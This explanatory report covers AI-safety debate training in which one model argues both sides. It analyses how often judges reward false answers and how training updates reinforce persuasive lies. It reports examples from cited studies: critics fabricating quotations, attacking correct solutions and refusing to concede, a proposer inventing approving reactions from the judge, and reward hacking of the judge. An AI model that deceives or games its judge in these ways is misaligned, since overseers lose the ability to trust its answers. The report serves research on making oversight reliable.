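# How often debate training rewards falsehood when one model argues both sides

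## Training one model to argue both sides

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI debaters argue about a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or another model, and training rewards the debater the judge picks. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate*. They hoped that a judge who could not answer the question alone could still tell which of two strong debaters had the better case, because each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

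Usually one model plays both debaters, which is convenient. But when the judge gets a debate wrong, training rewards that model for arguing a falsehood, and people will later ask the same model for answers.

### The debate game

In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe a question they used for debates between people in 2019. An ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in a glass of water. When the ice melts, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise?

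It stays the same. A floating cube pushes aside its own weight of water, the air in the bubble weighs next to nothing, and so the meltwater fills the space that the cube took up below the surface. But "it falls, because the air escapes" sounds fairly good too, which makes the question useful here. The game of Irving and colleagues would handle it like this:

1. Both debaters, Alice and Bob, see the question.
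2. Each of them states an answer. The two answers may be identical.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. If Alice has answered "the same", Alice might explain about displaced weight. If Bob has answered "it falls", Bob might point out that the bubble took up room under the water and has now gone.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "choose whoever told you the most useful true thing".
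5. One debater's win is the other's loss (the game is zero-sum), and each debater tries to make its own win as likely as possible.

After training, the model can give its opening answer and stop at step 2, without a debate. Debate during training is meant to improve that opening answer.

Irving and colleagues base the whole scheme on what they call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They reason that a liar has to defend an entire story, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw in it. For example, suppose Alice gives a wrong total for the number of primes below some enormous number. She must also say how many of them lie in the lower half of the range, so the count for at least one half is wrong. Bob points to that half, and Alice has to split it again. They repeat this until Alice makes a false claim about a single number, which the judge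 can check without counting the primes.

That works for primes, but Irving and colleagues say experiments are needed to find out whether it works for a given kind of question and a given judge. Early results with people were mixed. Barnes and colleagues found that in free-form debates, the dishonest debater could often dodge questions, pretend to misunderstand them or steer the conversation away from weak points in their argument. Even clever judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably reach the right answer. In response, the team changed the rules, for instance by making the debaters narrow the dispute to one claim at a time.

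If the central claim holds, it supports an *honest equilibrium*, which is a Nash equilibrium in which both debaters are truthful. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Suppose Alice and Bob both answer "the same" and both understand why. If Bob switched to "it falls", Alice would reply that the air weighs nothing, the judge would see the point, and Bob would win less often, so he has no reason to switch.

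Irving and colleagues hoped that every equilibrium of the game would be like this and that training would come close to one. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) reaches a similar result for an idealised game in which both debaters already know how the judge decides. That game ends with the first debater always proposing the true answer. Real debaters have to learn how the judge decides, and they may also learn its weaknesses. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the plain-language announcement of Irving and colleagues' paper, said that no theory guaranteed that training would reach optimal play or correct statements.

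### How a verdict changes the model

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train a model on verdicts. A language model writes by picking one fragment of text after another, and its weights, billions of adjustable numbers, set the probability of each pick. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several texts in response to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each text a numerical score, or reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring texts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The process then repeats with the updated model. Whether a score counts as high usually depends on a baseline, which is the reward expected in that situation.

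In debate, the score is the judge's verdict, and the algorithm has no other information about whether the water level falls. If the judge believes Bob, his argument about escaping air gets the high score, and training makes the model more likely to produce it, just as it would if the argument were correct.

In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment imitated self-play training without changing any weights. They had a model write many solutions to each problem, had a weaker model score them, and shifted probability towards the solutions with the best scores. On a set of programming problems with no opposing debater, stronger selection made the solutions win more often but made them correct less often. Adding an opponent that criticised the solutions removed this effect, which is the kind of result the inventors of debate had hoped for.

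### One model, two prompts

In shared-weight debate, Alice and Bob are one model under two different prompts, and the texts from both roles update the same weights. The code that Radhakrishnan published in Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* makes this very plain. One line sets debater A and debater B equal to the same model. The program then gives that model two prompts, one for each answer to a question, and collects two arguments. A judge model compares them, and the program turns the debate into two training examples: the winner's argument with a positive reward, and the loser's argument with a negative reward of the same size. (A second score for general quality went into the reward as well, but further experiments showed that it was unnecessary.)

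A larger and more recent study from Google DeepMind, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), trained one model both to solve mathematics problems, as Alice, and to criticise the solutions, as Bob. A weaker model with fixed weights judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes went to Alice, Alice's text received a reward of 0.75 and Bob's received 0.25. Each training batch was roughly half Alice's texts and half Bob's, and both updated the same weights.

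The original reason for sharing weights was to make the two debaters equally strong. Irving and colleagues worried that if Alice were much stronger than Bob, she could tell lies that he couldn't refute, and using one set of weights for both is an easy way to match their strength.

Using one model for both sides also has practical advantages. *SPIRAL* (2025), a system that trains language models on competitive games, does this because it saves memory and because every improvement in one role produces a tougher opponent for the other. The same approach has worked very well in Go and chess, where a player who gets better at winning from one side gets better at the game. But in debate, a model that gets better at winning with a false answer, such as "the water level falls" in the question about ice, gets better at misleading the judge.

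The model won't necessarily start telling ordinary users that the water level falls. Models behave differently under different prompts, and a habit learned under Bob's prompt might appear only under that prompt. But no barrier inside the model keeps the roles apart. Kenton and colleagues list as a disadvantage of sharing weights that Alice's learning and Bob's could interfere with each other. They kept the arrangement partly because two separate models would have taken twice the memory.

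### Who has to defend the falsehood

How often the model practises arguing for a false claim depends heavily on who chooses the positions. Experimenters have used three main formats, and the ice cube example has a different result in each.

In an *assigned-side debate*, the experimenter uses the prompt to assign each debater an answer to defend. Alice must defend "it stays the same" and Bob must defend "it falls". Bob's answer is false, but he has to defend it however well the model understands floating ice. One debater in every such debate must defend a false answer, so half of the arguments the model writes are for wrong answers.

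In a *free-choice debate*, the format of the 2018 proposal, Alice and Bob each pick their own answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Both may correctly say "the same" and compete over who explains it better, in which case the judge rewards a true opening answer whoever wins. But both may also say "it falls", and then the judge has to reward a wrong answer. The format doesn't prevent honest mistakes, or stop a debater from picking the wrong answer because this judge tends to like it.

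In a *proposer-critic debate*, Alice proposes an answer, and Bob earns a reward when the judge rejects it. If Alice wrongly answers "it falls", Bob can win by telling the truth. If she correctly answers "it stays the same", Bob doesn't have to lie and may concede that she is right, but then he loses. He can win only by getting the judge to reject the correct answer.

The proposer-critic format doesn't formally require either side to defend a falsehood, but it rewards the critic for doing so whenever the proposer is right and the critic wins anyway. Models seem to respond to this incentive. Kenton and colleagues gave Bob, the critic, a prompt that described Bob as an honest broker and asked for confirmation of correct solutions. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did so late in training, when Bob behaved just as it did under a prompt that asked for the strongest case against Alice,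 the proposer. As Alice gets more accurate, Bob can win honestly in a smaller share of debates.

Some debate setups combine chosen and assigned sides. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), one debater chooses a stance and the opponent has to take the other. When exactly one of the two stances is right, one debater ends up defending the wrong one, just as when both sides are assigned.

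### "No one is forced to lie"

Irving and colleagues, who invented debate, saw this issue. In a short section of their 2018 paper titled "No one is forced to lie", they contrast their game with a court case or a school debating contest. Their debaters choose what to argue for and may both argue for the same thing. No player earns a reward specifically for fooling the judge, so the method does not explicitly train models to deceive, which Irving and colleagues count as an advantage.

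In their own experiment, they still assigned the sides. Two debaters looked at a picture of a handwritten digit, and one had to argue for the true digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, a small image classifier that was shown nothing else. With six pixels in total, and with the liar committed in advance to a particular wrong digit, the honest debater won on 88.9 percent of the images. Assigning the sides makes sense as a test, because if honesty beats every liar, a debater that was free to choose would choose honesty. It also did no harm here, because a search algorithm picked the pixels and the debaters had no weights for a successful lie to change.

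Later researchers used the same design in training, where successful lies do change the model's weights. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model to debate questions about short stories that the judge could not read. One copy defended the correct answer, and the other defended the wrong answer that human annotators had marked as the most tempting. Radhakrishnan's runs at Anthropic also had the model argue for both answers to every question. After the training by Arnesen and colleagues, the judge picked the right answer 4 percentage points more often. But judge accuracy doesn't show how spending half its training defending wrong answers affects the debater.

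Assigned sides remain common, at least in experiments that test judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the instructions forbid debaters to concede or abandon their assigned statement. Two debaters who both give the right answer have little to disagree about, and experimenters need some debaters to lie if they want to measure how well a judge spots lies. As a training method, however, assigning sides differs from the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, so how often lies win in one may be a poor guide to how often they win in the other.

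Even when debaters choose their own answers, training still rewards them for being convincing. In a section titled "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!", Irving and colleagues conceded that this does sound like training for deception. They considered rewarding both debaters whenever both were honest. But nobody has a definition of honesty that a training program could apply in advance, and debaters with a common interest could agree to tell the same lie, so Irving and colleagues kept the contest. Arcadia Alignment's researchers worry that today's models may become compelling faster than they become accurate on questions that are hard to verify.

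Shared-weight debate raises two questions. The first is how often the judge rewards a falsehood, whether it is Alice's wrong answer or Bob's bogus objection to a right one. The second is whether practice at defending falsehoods makes the model better at persuading people of them, even in debates where its lies lose.

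## What counts as a rewarded falsehood and how to count it

A *rewarded falsehood* is a win that the judge gives to a debater or critic whose position is false. A debater who gives an answer takes the position that it is right, and a critic takes the position that the proposer's answer is wrong.

In the ice cube question, Alice's "it falls" is a rewarded falsehood if the judge accepts it. If Alice correctly says "it stays the same" and Bob gets the judge to reject her answer, Bob's criticism is the rewarded falsehood.

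### Hard cases

An honest mistake counts as a rewarded falsehood if it wins. If Alice says "it falls" because the model never learned how floating ice works, and the judge agrees, she gets the same reward as she would for a deliberate lie. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters close to the honest equilibrium would sometimes miss arguments but would not mislead the judge on purpose. Even if they were right, any mistakes that won would still count.

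Now suppose Alice correctly answers that the level stays the same, but her reason is that ice and water are equally dense. (Ice is less dense, which is why it floats.) If she wins, this does not count as a rewarded falsehood, because her answer is true. Kenton and colleagues score solutions the same way, by comparing the final answer with a reference answer, and they acknowledge that a model can reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. This method therefore misses the false sentence about density, which training still rewards. Counting every false sentence would include it, but somebody would have to check every sentence.

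A critic can also be right for an invented reason. Alice says "it falls", and Bob replies that she misread the question, which he claims was about salt water, though it never mentioned salt. Alice's answer is wrong, so Bob's position is true and his win doesn't count as a rewarded falsehood. In one set of runs, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. The critic then routinely made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. When the solution happened to be wrong, such a bluff led the judge to the right verdict, so the count excludes it even though it taught the critic to bluff.

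Conversely, Bob may say only true things and still win with a false position. With the standard judge, the critic in these experiments learned to point out steps that the proposer had skipped. If the judge then rejects a correct final answer, the win counts as a false criticism. Bob may not need to allege an error at all. One of the prompts told a critic that could find no mistake to direct the judge to the part of the solution that most needed checking. In one debate the critic did this with a correct piece of calculus, but the judge sided with the proposer.

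Some rejections of correct answers are arguably fair. Kenton and colleagues told their judge to mark a solution incorrect if it relied on advanced outside results without proving them. A solution could break that rule and still have the right final answer. A judge who rejected it would be following instructions, but the rejection would count as an error when scored against the answer key.

If Alice says "it falls" and Bob says "it rises" in a free-choice debate and both are wrong, the win counts as a rewarded falsehood even though picking the other debater would also have rewarded one. Kenton and colleagues tried allowing draws, which might avoid this problem, in preliminary experiments with their proposer-critic format, but the results were no better than training without a critic.

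Finally, the reward may not be all or nothing. Kenton and colleagues split the reward by the judge's votes, so a critic who attacks a correct solution and loses still earns something for each vote it wins. Arnesen and colleagues used the judge's confidence as the reward, so a false side that lost with 45 percent of the judge's confidence still received 0.45. An experimenter can count only majority wins or count each vote as a fraction of a win. The formulas below work for both methods, but the results can differ. For example, Kenton and colleagues found that quibbles about a problem's wording sometimes won the critic a few votes but rarely a majority.

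### Falsity and deception

Whether an answer is false depends only on the question and the answer. Deception also depends on whether the model had reason to know better.

Kenton and colleagues give a good example of how hard this is to settle, from a run in which the proposer had no critic. A boss gives a secretary nine letters in order during the day, putting each on top of a pile. Whenever there is time, the secretary types the top letter. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. In how many orders could the secretary type the remaining letters that afternoon?

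The model answered 128. Its solution counted the 2⁷ combinations of letters 1 to 7 that might still be in the pile and assumed that letter 9 would always come next. But the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it might arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others. Including those cases gives 704. The solution then presented made-up reactions from Bob and the judge, in which neither found a flaw, and included the words "Very easy to follow. Correct. Easy win." The judge accepted 128.

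The answer is false, but it's much less clear that it is deceptive. Although the model was writing to persuade, a person could easily make the same mistake, and nothing in the printed solution shows that the model had worked out 704 or doubted 128.

Deception is easy to identify when the experimenters ask for it. In another test, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to solve each problem correctly in its private reasoning and then plant an error in the solution it showed the judge. Early in training, the model sometimes revealed the deception by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Without such a prompt, an experimenter has to find other evidence of whether the model could tell its answer was wrong.

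In one of their side experiments, they trained a critic with the answer key, rewarding it for correctly saying whether a solution was right, and it learned to do this reasonably well on new problems. So the model had the capacity to tell right solutions from wrong ones, and a critic that attacks a correct solution may well have had reason to think it was correct. But critics in ordinary debate training never see the answer key, so the experiment doesn't show that they recognised the correct solutions they attacked.

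Whether a debater knows better can also be a matter of degree. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, discuss *obfuscated arguments*, which both debaters know contain a flaw, but finding it would take far more computation than either has. A debater who wins with such an argument has reason to distrust it but cannot say what is wrong with it.

Assigning sides makes it harder still to decide what counts as deception. In Arnesen and colleagues' study, the debaters could read the whole story, so one defending the wrong answer could have known it was wrong. But it was following instructions, like a student in a school debating contest, so it seems a stretch to call that deception.

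For these reasons, experiments measure falsity. An answer key can settle it automatically for thousands of debates, but there is no such key for what a model knew. Buhl and colleagues go further and define honesty as "outputting correct answers". This suits their argument that an AI system is safe because it makes few errors and because even the worst errors, in that number, could not do unacceptable harm. The number of false answers is then an upper limit on the number of deceptive ones, so the argument doesn't depend on the model's motives.

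Whether a model is lying or mistaken matters for what debate training teaches, but a count of rewarded falsehoods doesn't separate the two. If one model wins 5 percent of its debates with honest mistakes and another wins 5 percent with lies, their counts are the same. Better mathematical training could fix the first model, but the second already knows the mathematics. The count also can't be used to tell whether lies make up a growing share of the falsehoods as the total falls.

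### The rate when the experimenter assigns sides

In an assigned-side debate with one right and one wrong answer, the judge rewards a falsehood whenever they pick the wrong answer, so the rate of rewarded falsehood is one minus the judge's accuracy. A judge who is right 80 percent of the time rewards a falsehood in 20 percent of debates. Arnesen and colleagues reported a gain of 4 percentage points in judge accuracy, which means four fewer false wins per hundred debates.

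The rate depends on which falsehood the false side has to defend. In the handwritten-digit experiment of Irving and colleagues, the liar could try all nine wrong digits on each image, and it won if any of them fooled the judge. It won on 11.1 percent of images, mostly by claiming that the digit was an 8 or a 9. It would have won less often if it had been assigned a wrong digit at random. When it didn't have to name a digit and won whenever the judge guessed wrong, it won on 25.6 percent of images.

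### The rate when debaters choose their answers

In a free-choice debate, let *x* be the chance that a debater picks a false answer, and let *a* be the chance that a true answer beats a false one. Since Alice and Bob are the same model, *x* is the same for both, at least if their prompts are equivalent. There are three possibilities:

- Both answers are true, with probability (1 − *x*)². No false answer can win.
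- One is true and one is false, with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*). The false one wins with probability 1 − *a*.
- Both are false, with probability *x*². A false answer is certain to win.

Adding these up gives the rate of rewarded falsehood:

2*x*(1 − *x*)(1 − *a*) + *x*²

For example, if the model picks a false answer 30 percent of the time and truth beats falsehood 80 percent of the time, the rate is 0.084 + 0.09, or about 17 percent. More than half of that, the 0.09, comes from debates in which both answers are false, so even a perfect judge could not bring the rate below 9 percent. If the judge chooses between truth and falsehood at random (*a* = 0.5), the formula reduces to *x*, and false answers win exactly as often as the model proposes them.

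The formula assumes that Alice and Bob make their mistakes independently. This is roughly reasonable for two attempts at one question, but not across a set of questions, because some are harder than others. Kenton and colleagues note that a problem's difficulty is the main reason several attempts at it tend to succeed or fail together. In an extreme case, the model might always fail on 30 percent of questions and never fail on the rest. Its average *x* would still be 0.3, but both debaters would be wrong on every hard question, so the rate would be 30 percent instead of 17. It is safe to apply the formula to each question separately and then average the results.

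### The rate when one debater criticises the other

In a proposer-critic debate, false answers and false criticisms need separate terms. Let *c* be the share of Alice's proposals that are correct. Then the rate is:

(1 − *c*) × P(accept given wrong) + *c* × P(reject given correct)

P(accept given wrong) is the chance that the judge accepts a proposal when it is wrong, and P(reject given correct) is the chance that the judge rejects one when it is correct. The first measures how often Alice's false answers win, and the second measures how often Bob's false criticisms win.

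Suppose the judge accepts 20 percent of wrong proposals and rejects 10 percent of correct ones. The table compares 1,000 debates in which the proposer is right 70 percent of the time with 1,000 in which it is right 95 percent of the time.

| | *c* = 0.70 | *c* = 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer, judge accepts | 630 | 855 |
| Correct answer, judge rejects (false criticism wins) | 70 | 95 |
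| Wrong answer, judge accepts (false answer wins) | 60 | 10 |
| Wrong answer, judge rejects | 240 | 40 |
| Judge's accuracy | 87% | 89.5% |

At first, false answers win 6 percent of debates and false criticisms win 7 percent. Once Alice is right 95 percent of the time, false answers win only 1 percent and false criticisms win 9.5 percent. The total falls slightly, from 13 to 10.5 percent, but Bob now makes nine in ten of the falsehoods that win.

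The result looks even worse as a share of Bob's wins. When Alice was right 70 percent of the time, Bob won 310 debates, 70 of them with false criticisms. With the better Alice, he wins 135, 95 of them with false criticisms, so about 70 percent of his wins come from attacking correct answers. The judge is no easier to fool than before, but Bob has fewer real mistakes to find.

In real training, the judge's error rates change as the debaters learn, so the numbers won't follow this pattern exactly. But if the judge sometimes rejects correct answers, the critic will get more false wins as correct answers become more common, unless the rate of those rejections falls fast enough to offset the increase.

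These rates are per debate, and training may not use every text in a debate. Kenton and colleagues picked one turn at random from each debate, had the model write several versions of it, and updated the weights using only those versions. In a setup like theirs, the 6 percent would apply to Alice's half of the training texts and the 7 percent to Bob's.

### Why accuracy is not enough

The judge's accuracy combines the two kinds of error, so a large drop in one can hide a rise in the other. In this example, accuracy rises from 87 to 89.5 percent even though false criticisms go from 70 wins to 95.

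Accuracy can also make a useless judge look good. If 95 percent of proposals are correct, a judge who accepts every proposal without reading it is right 95 percent of the time, which is more often than the judge in the table.

Kenton and colleagues instead track the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, or MCC, which measures how closely the judge's verdicts follow the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 for one who is always wrong. The formula uses all four counts from the table:

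MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Here TP (true positives) is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, and TN (true negatives) is the number of wrong answers the judge rejects. FP (false positives) is the number of winning false answers, and FN (false negatives) is the number of winning false criticisms. For the judge who accepts everything, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which counts as 0 by convention.

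In the worked example, the MCC falls from 0.69 to 0.45 while accuracy rises. The drop is a useful warning that the judge's rejections have become much less trustworthy. However, the judge's error rates are the same in both columns, and the MCC falls only because correct answers have become more common. Kenton and colleagues use a falling MCC as their working definition of reward hacking, in which the model learns to exploit the judge's errors, but a proposer that honestly improves can also lower the MCC.

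This effect was probably small in their experiments. The proposer started at roughly 65 percent accuracy and reached about 75 percent with debate training. With the error rates from the example, that improvement would lower the MCC only from 0.70 to 0.68. The problem would be more serious with a proposer that was nearly always right.

The MCC also can't show which debater is winning with falsehoods. Swapping FP and FN doesn't change the result, so 95 false criticisms and 10 false answers give the same score as the reverse, if the other two counts stay the same. To tell these cases apart, experimenters have to report how often the judge accepts wrong answers, how often it rejects correct ones, and what share of proposals are correct.

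## What an update does when a falsehood wins or loses

Two training runs can reward falsehood equally often and still change the model in different ways, because the effect of a winning falsehood on the weights depends on which other texts the training algorithm compares it with. Those texts include true answers in a free-choice debate, but in an assigned-side debate they may all be defences of the same falsehood.

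### The update from one debate

Reinforcement learning for language models usually relies on some version of the policy-gradient rule. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, give it in a form that amounts to this for a single text:

change in weights ∝ (*R* − *b*) × ∇ log π(text | prompt)

*R* is the reward, *b* is the baseline, and *R* − *b* is the *advantage*. π(text | prompt) is the probability that the model writes this text in response to this prompt, and ∇ log π is the direction of weight change that raises that probability fastest. The update moves the weights in that direction if the advantage is positive, making the text more likely, and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

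Suppose Alice correctly answers that the water level stays the same, Bob answers that it falls, and the judge believes Bob. The winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and the baseline is 0.5. The debate then produces this update:

change in weights ∝ 0.5 × ∇ log π(Bob's text | Bob's prompt) − 0.5 × ∇ log π(Alice's text | Alice's prompt)

One wrong verdict makes Bob's lie more likely and the honest case that lost to it less likely. If Alice and Bob were separate models, the developers could discard Bob after training, and only the damage to Alice would remain. In shared-weight debate, both changes go into the model that people will use.

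The update sizes change if the algorithm keeps a separate baseline for each side. If the false side wins 20 percent of the time, its baseline is 0.2 and the true side's is 0.8. When the false side wins, it gets an advantage of +0.8 and the true side gets −0.8. When it loses, it gets −0.2 and the true side gets +0.2. One win for the false side therefore moves the weights as much as four losses do, and at this win rate there are four losses for every win.

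These calculations for debate, and the ones that follow, are this report's own derivations from general results about training algorithms, not findings from a debate run. They simplify by treating each text as if training could adjust its probability separately. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a model write eight answers to each of a set of mathematics problems. For each problem, they made a single update, measured how the probabilities of the correct answers changed, and reset the model before the next problem. Some correct answers barely gained probability, and others became less likely. This happened mostly when the wrong answers were nearly right, because the penalty on a wrong answer also fell on the reasoning it shared with the correct ones.

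A lie about floating ice may also share most of its sentences with the honest explanation, so penalising the lie when it loses could make the honest explanation less likely too. But Alice and Bob write under different prompts, which may reduce this effect. Dropping the penalties would not help either. When Deng and colleagues dropped them, updates generally raised the probability of correct answers by more, but average performance after full training was 1.3 percent worse.

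### When true and false answers compete

In a free-choice debate, the same prompt can produce a true answer or a false one. As before, let *x* be the chance that a debater picks a false answer and *a* the chance that a true answer beats a false one. If both answers are true or both are false, each debater wins half the time. Against another copy of the model, the two kinds of answer then have these chances of winning:

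- A true answer wins with probability (1 − *x*)/2 + *xa*.
- A false answer wins with probability (1 − *x*)(1 − *a*) + *x*/2.

The difference between them is *a* − ½ for any *x*. Training therefore makes false answers rarer if truth beats falsehood more than half the time, and more common if it wins less than half the time.

With the earlier figures of *x* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.8, a true answer wins 59 percent of the time and a false one wins 29 percent. The baseline is 0.5, so the average advantage is +0.09 for true answers and −0.21 for false ones. False answers that win still get a positive advantage, but the negative advantages from those that lose outweigh it.

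Letting debaters choose their answers does give the protection that Irving and colleagues wanted, but only question by question. If the judge finds "it falls" more convincing than "it stays the same", training on that question favours the false answer, even if the judge is right about nearly everything else.

A persuasive lie can also survive when lies in general do badly. If almost all of the model's answers are already true, the baseline is close to 0.5, so a false argument about escaping air that wins 60 percent of its debates is above the baseline, and training makes it more likely. If two equally common lies win 40 percent and 10 percent of the time, both become less likely, but the 10 percent one disappears faster, so the remaining lies are more convincing on average.

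The proposer in a proposer-critic debate also chooses between true and false answers. In the earlier table, the judge accepted 90 percent of correct proposals and 20 percent of wrong ones. If 70 percent of Alice's proposals are correct, her baseline is 0.69, and the average advantage is +0.21 for a correct proposal and −0.49 for a wrong one. Even a judge who accepts only 10 percent of correct proposals and 5 percent of wrong ones pushes Alice towards the truth, though much more weakly.

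### When the prompt fixes the side

In an assigned-side debate, Bob's prompt requires him to defend "it falls". Suppose the model can make two arguments for this and uses them equally often. One is that the air escapes, which wins 15 percent of the time. The other is that ice shrinks as it melts, which is true but misleading, and wins 5 percent of the time. Bob's average win rate is 10 percent, so with a baseline of 0.1, the escaping-air argument has an average advantage of +0.05 and the shrinking-ice argument has −0.05. Training shifts Bob towards the escaping-air argument, which misleads this judge more often.

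Bob loses 90 percent of these debates, but losing doesn't teach the model to stop lying, because Bob can't switch to the true answer, which is assigned to Alice. Training can only reinforce some ways of defending "it falls" over others.

A higher baseline doesn't help. If *b* is 0.5, the average advantages are −0.35 for escaping air and −0.45 for shrinking ice, so the update pushes both arguments down. But the probabilities of everything Bob might write must add up to 100 percent, so if these are his only two arguments, they can't both become less likely. Because the update pushes harder against shrinking ice, probability moves to escaping air by exactly as much as before.

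Han and Hu give the general result that subtracting any baseline that does not depend on the text leaves the expected update unchanged. If the baseline *b* is the same for every text, its contribution to the expected update is *b* times the average of ∇ log π over all the texts the model might write. That average is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1, so raising some of them must lower others.

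The expected update for the false side is therefore the one that raises its chance of winning fastest, whether that chance is now 40 percent or 1 percent. A debater assigned to defend a falsehood is always training to defend it better against the current opponent and judge. Its win rate may still fall, because the honest side is improving too. Experiments are needed to show whether models actually become more persuasive this way.

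Assigning sides also trains the model not to admit the truth. Suppose that in 10 percent of debates Bob ignores his instructions and concedes that the level stays the same, and that he always loses when he does. In the other 90 percent he lies, and the lies win 10 percent of the time. His baseline is 0.09, so a concession has an advantage of −0.09 and the lies average +0.01. Training therefore makes the concession, Bob's only honest answer, less likely.

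A critic is in almost the same position when training compares several critiques of one correct solution, as Kenton and colleagues' sampling method allows. The critic's only honest alternative to a false criticism is to concede, which will probably lose. So in a proposer-critic debate, true and false answers compete in Alice's role, but when her answer is correct, Bob has no honest response that can win on merit.

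The cancellation is less exact in practice. Training often uses texts from a slightly different version of the model and corrects for this by weighting each text according to how much more likely the current model is to write it. Engineers usually cap or discard extreme weights to keep training stable. Han and Hu show that with such limits, adding a constant to every reward can change the expected update. The limits might therefore push a debater that nearly always loses somewhat further toward or away from its usual arguments, regardless of whether those arguments are true.

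### Separate baselines for separate roles

The baseline doesn't change the expected update, but it greatly affects the noise. If the false side wins 10 percent of the time, the average squared advantage is 0.25 with a baseline of 0.5 but only 0.09 with a baseline of 0.1. At a win rate of 1 percent, it is about 25 times larger with a baseline of 0.5 than with a baseline of 0.01. A poor baseline produces large updates in almost random directions, which have to cancel out over many debates.

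This is why systems that train one model in several roles often give each role its own baseline. *SPIRAL* keeps a moving average of the rewards for each role in each game and subtracts it from the reward, a method called role-conditioned advantage estimation. When the model was trained without these baselines, the reasoning it wrote before each move gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44 to 40 percent. When it was trained with the baselines, the score rose from 40 to 47 percent.

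*Dr. MAS* (2026), a method for training teams of language-model agents, subtracts each agent's own average reward from its rewards and also divides by their standard deviation. The paper shows that a single baseline for the whole team can fit some agents so badly that their updates become very large.

A single model can be trained with a separate baseline for each role. In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained cooperating teams to solve mathematics and programming problems. They compared rewards only between texts for the same problem and role, even when every role updated the same weights. They point out that choosing which texts to compare is separate from choosing which weights to update. If Alice and Bob share weights, training on Bob's lies still changes Alice's weights, even when Bob has his own baseline.

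In an assigned-side debate, the baseline for each role also has to be kept by side rather than by speaker. If debaters A and B each defend the false answer half the time, a per-speaker baseline settles near 0.5. The expected update is the same as with a per-side baseline, but nearly every lie loses and gets −0.5, and the updates are much noisier.

Zeng and colleagues found another way roles can affect shared weights unequally. Their algorithm averaged the training signal over each text's length, so a short text counted as much as a long one. Roles that wrote short texts got more than their share of the update, and the roles that solved the problems learned slowly. In one team, correcting for length cut the training needed to reach 90 percent of the available improvement from 281 steps to 136. A debate with long solutions and brief critiques could have the same problem, which would give the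 critic a disproportionately large influence over the shared weights for the number of texts it writes. But critics that reason privately at length before writing may not produce short texts overall.

### One win in eight

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, has the model write a group of texts for the same prompt and uses the group's average reward as the baseline, instead of a long-run average. The group's average includes each text's own reward, so it isn't strictly independent of that text. But Han and Hu show that including that reward only multiplies the update by a constant, 7/8 for a group of eight, compared with averaging only the other texts.

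Suppose Bob writes eight defences of "it falls", and one wins. The winner gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the average is 0.125. Subtracting that average gives the winning lie an advantage of +0.875 and each losing lie −0.125. These advantages add up to zero, so the update moves probability from the seven losing lies to the winning one and doesn't discourage lying in general.

Standard GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, about 0.33 here, which gives advantages of about +2.65 and −0.38. As *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, leaving out this division makes the advantages nearly three times smaller for one success in eight, and the factor grows with group size.

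If all eight lies lose, the average is 0 and every advantage is 0, so the group contributes nothing to the update and Bob is neither rewarded nor penalized for lying. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call this a silent group. A group is also silent when every text wins, so if each text wins with probability *p*, a group of *G* texts is silent with probability *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*.

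If a falsehood wins 1 percent of the time, about 7.7 percent of groups of eight, or roughly one in thirteen, contain a win and teach the model something about how to mislead the judge. The other 92.3 percent or so produce no update, so they do nothing to undo what it learned.

One training method, DAPO, avoids wasting effort on silent groups by discarding them and sampling again until it has groups with both wins and losses. This is sensible for mathematics problems with an answer checker, because a rare success on a hard problem is valuable. If a developer used DAPO for the false side of a debate with a 1 percent win rate, every group used for training would contain a winning lie, instead of one in thirteen. Each update would then contain about thirteen times as much training in successful lying, unless the developer also reduced the number of groups.

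### How much rare wins teach

The average strength of the signal follows from the same arithmetic. With the baseline at *p*, a winning text has an advantage of 1 − *p* and occurs with probability *p*. A losing text has an advantage of −*p* and occurs with probability 1 − *p*. The expected update is:

*p*(1 − *p*) × (average direction of winning texts − average direction of losing texts)

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest at *p* = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as lies win less often. A judge who is hard to fool therefore protects the model by weakening its training to lie. But the factor is never negative, so no win rate makes training on the false side discourage lying.

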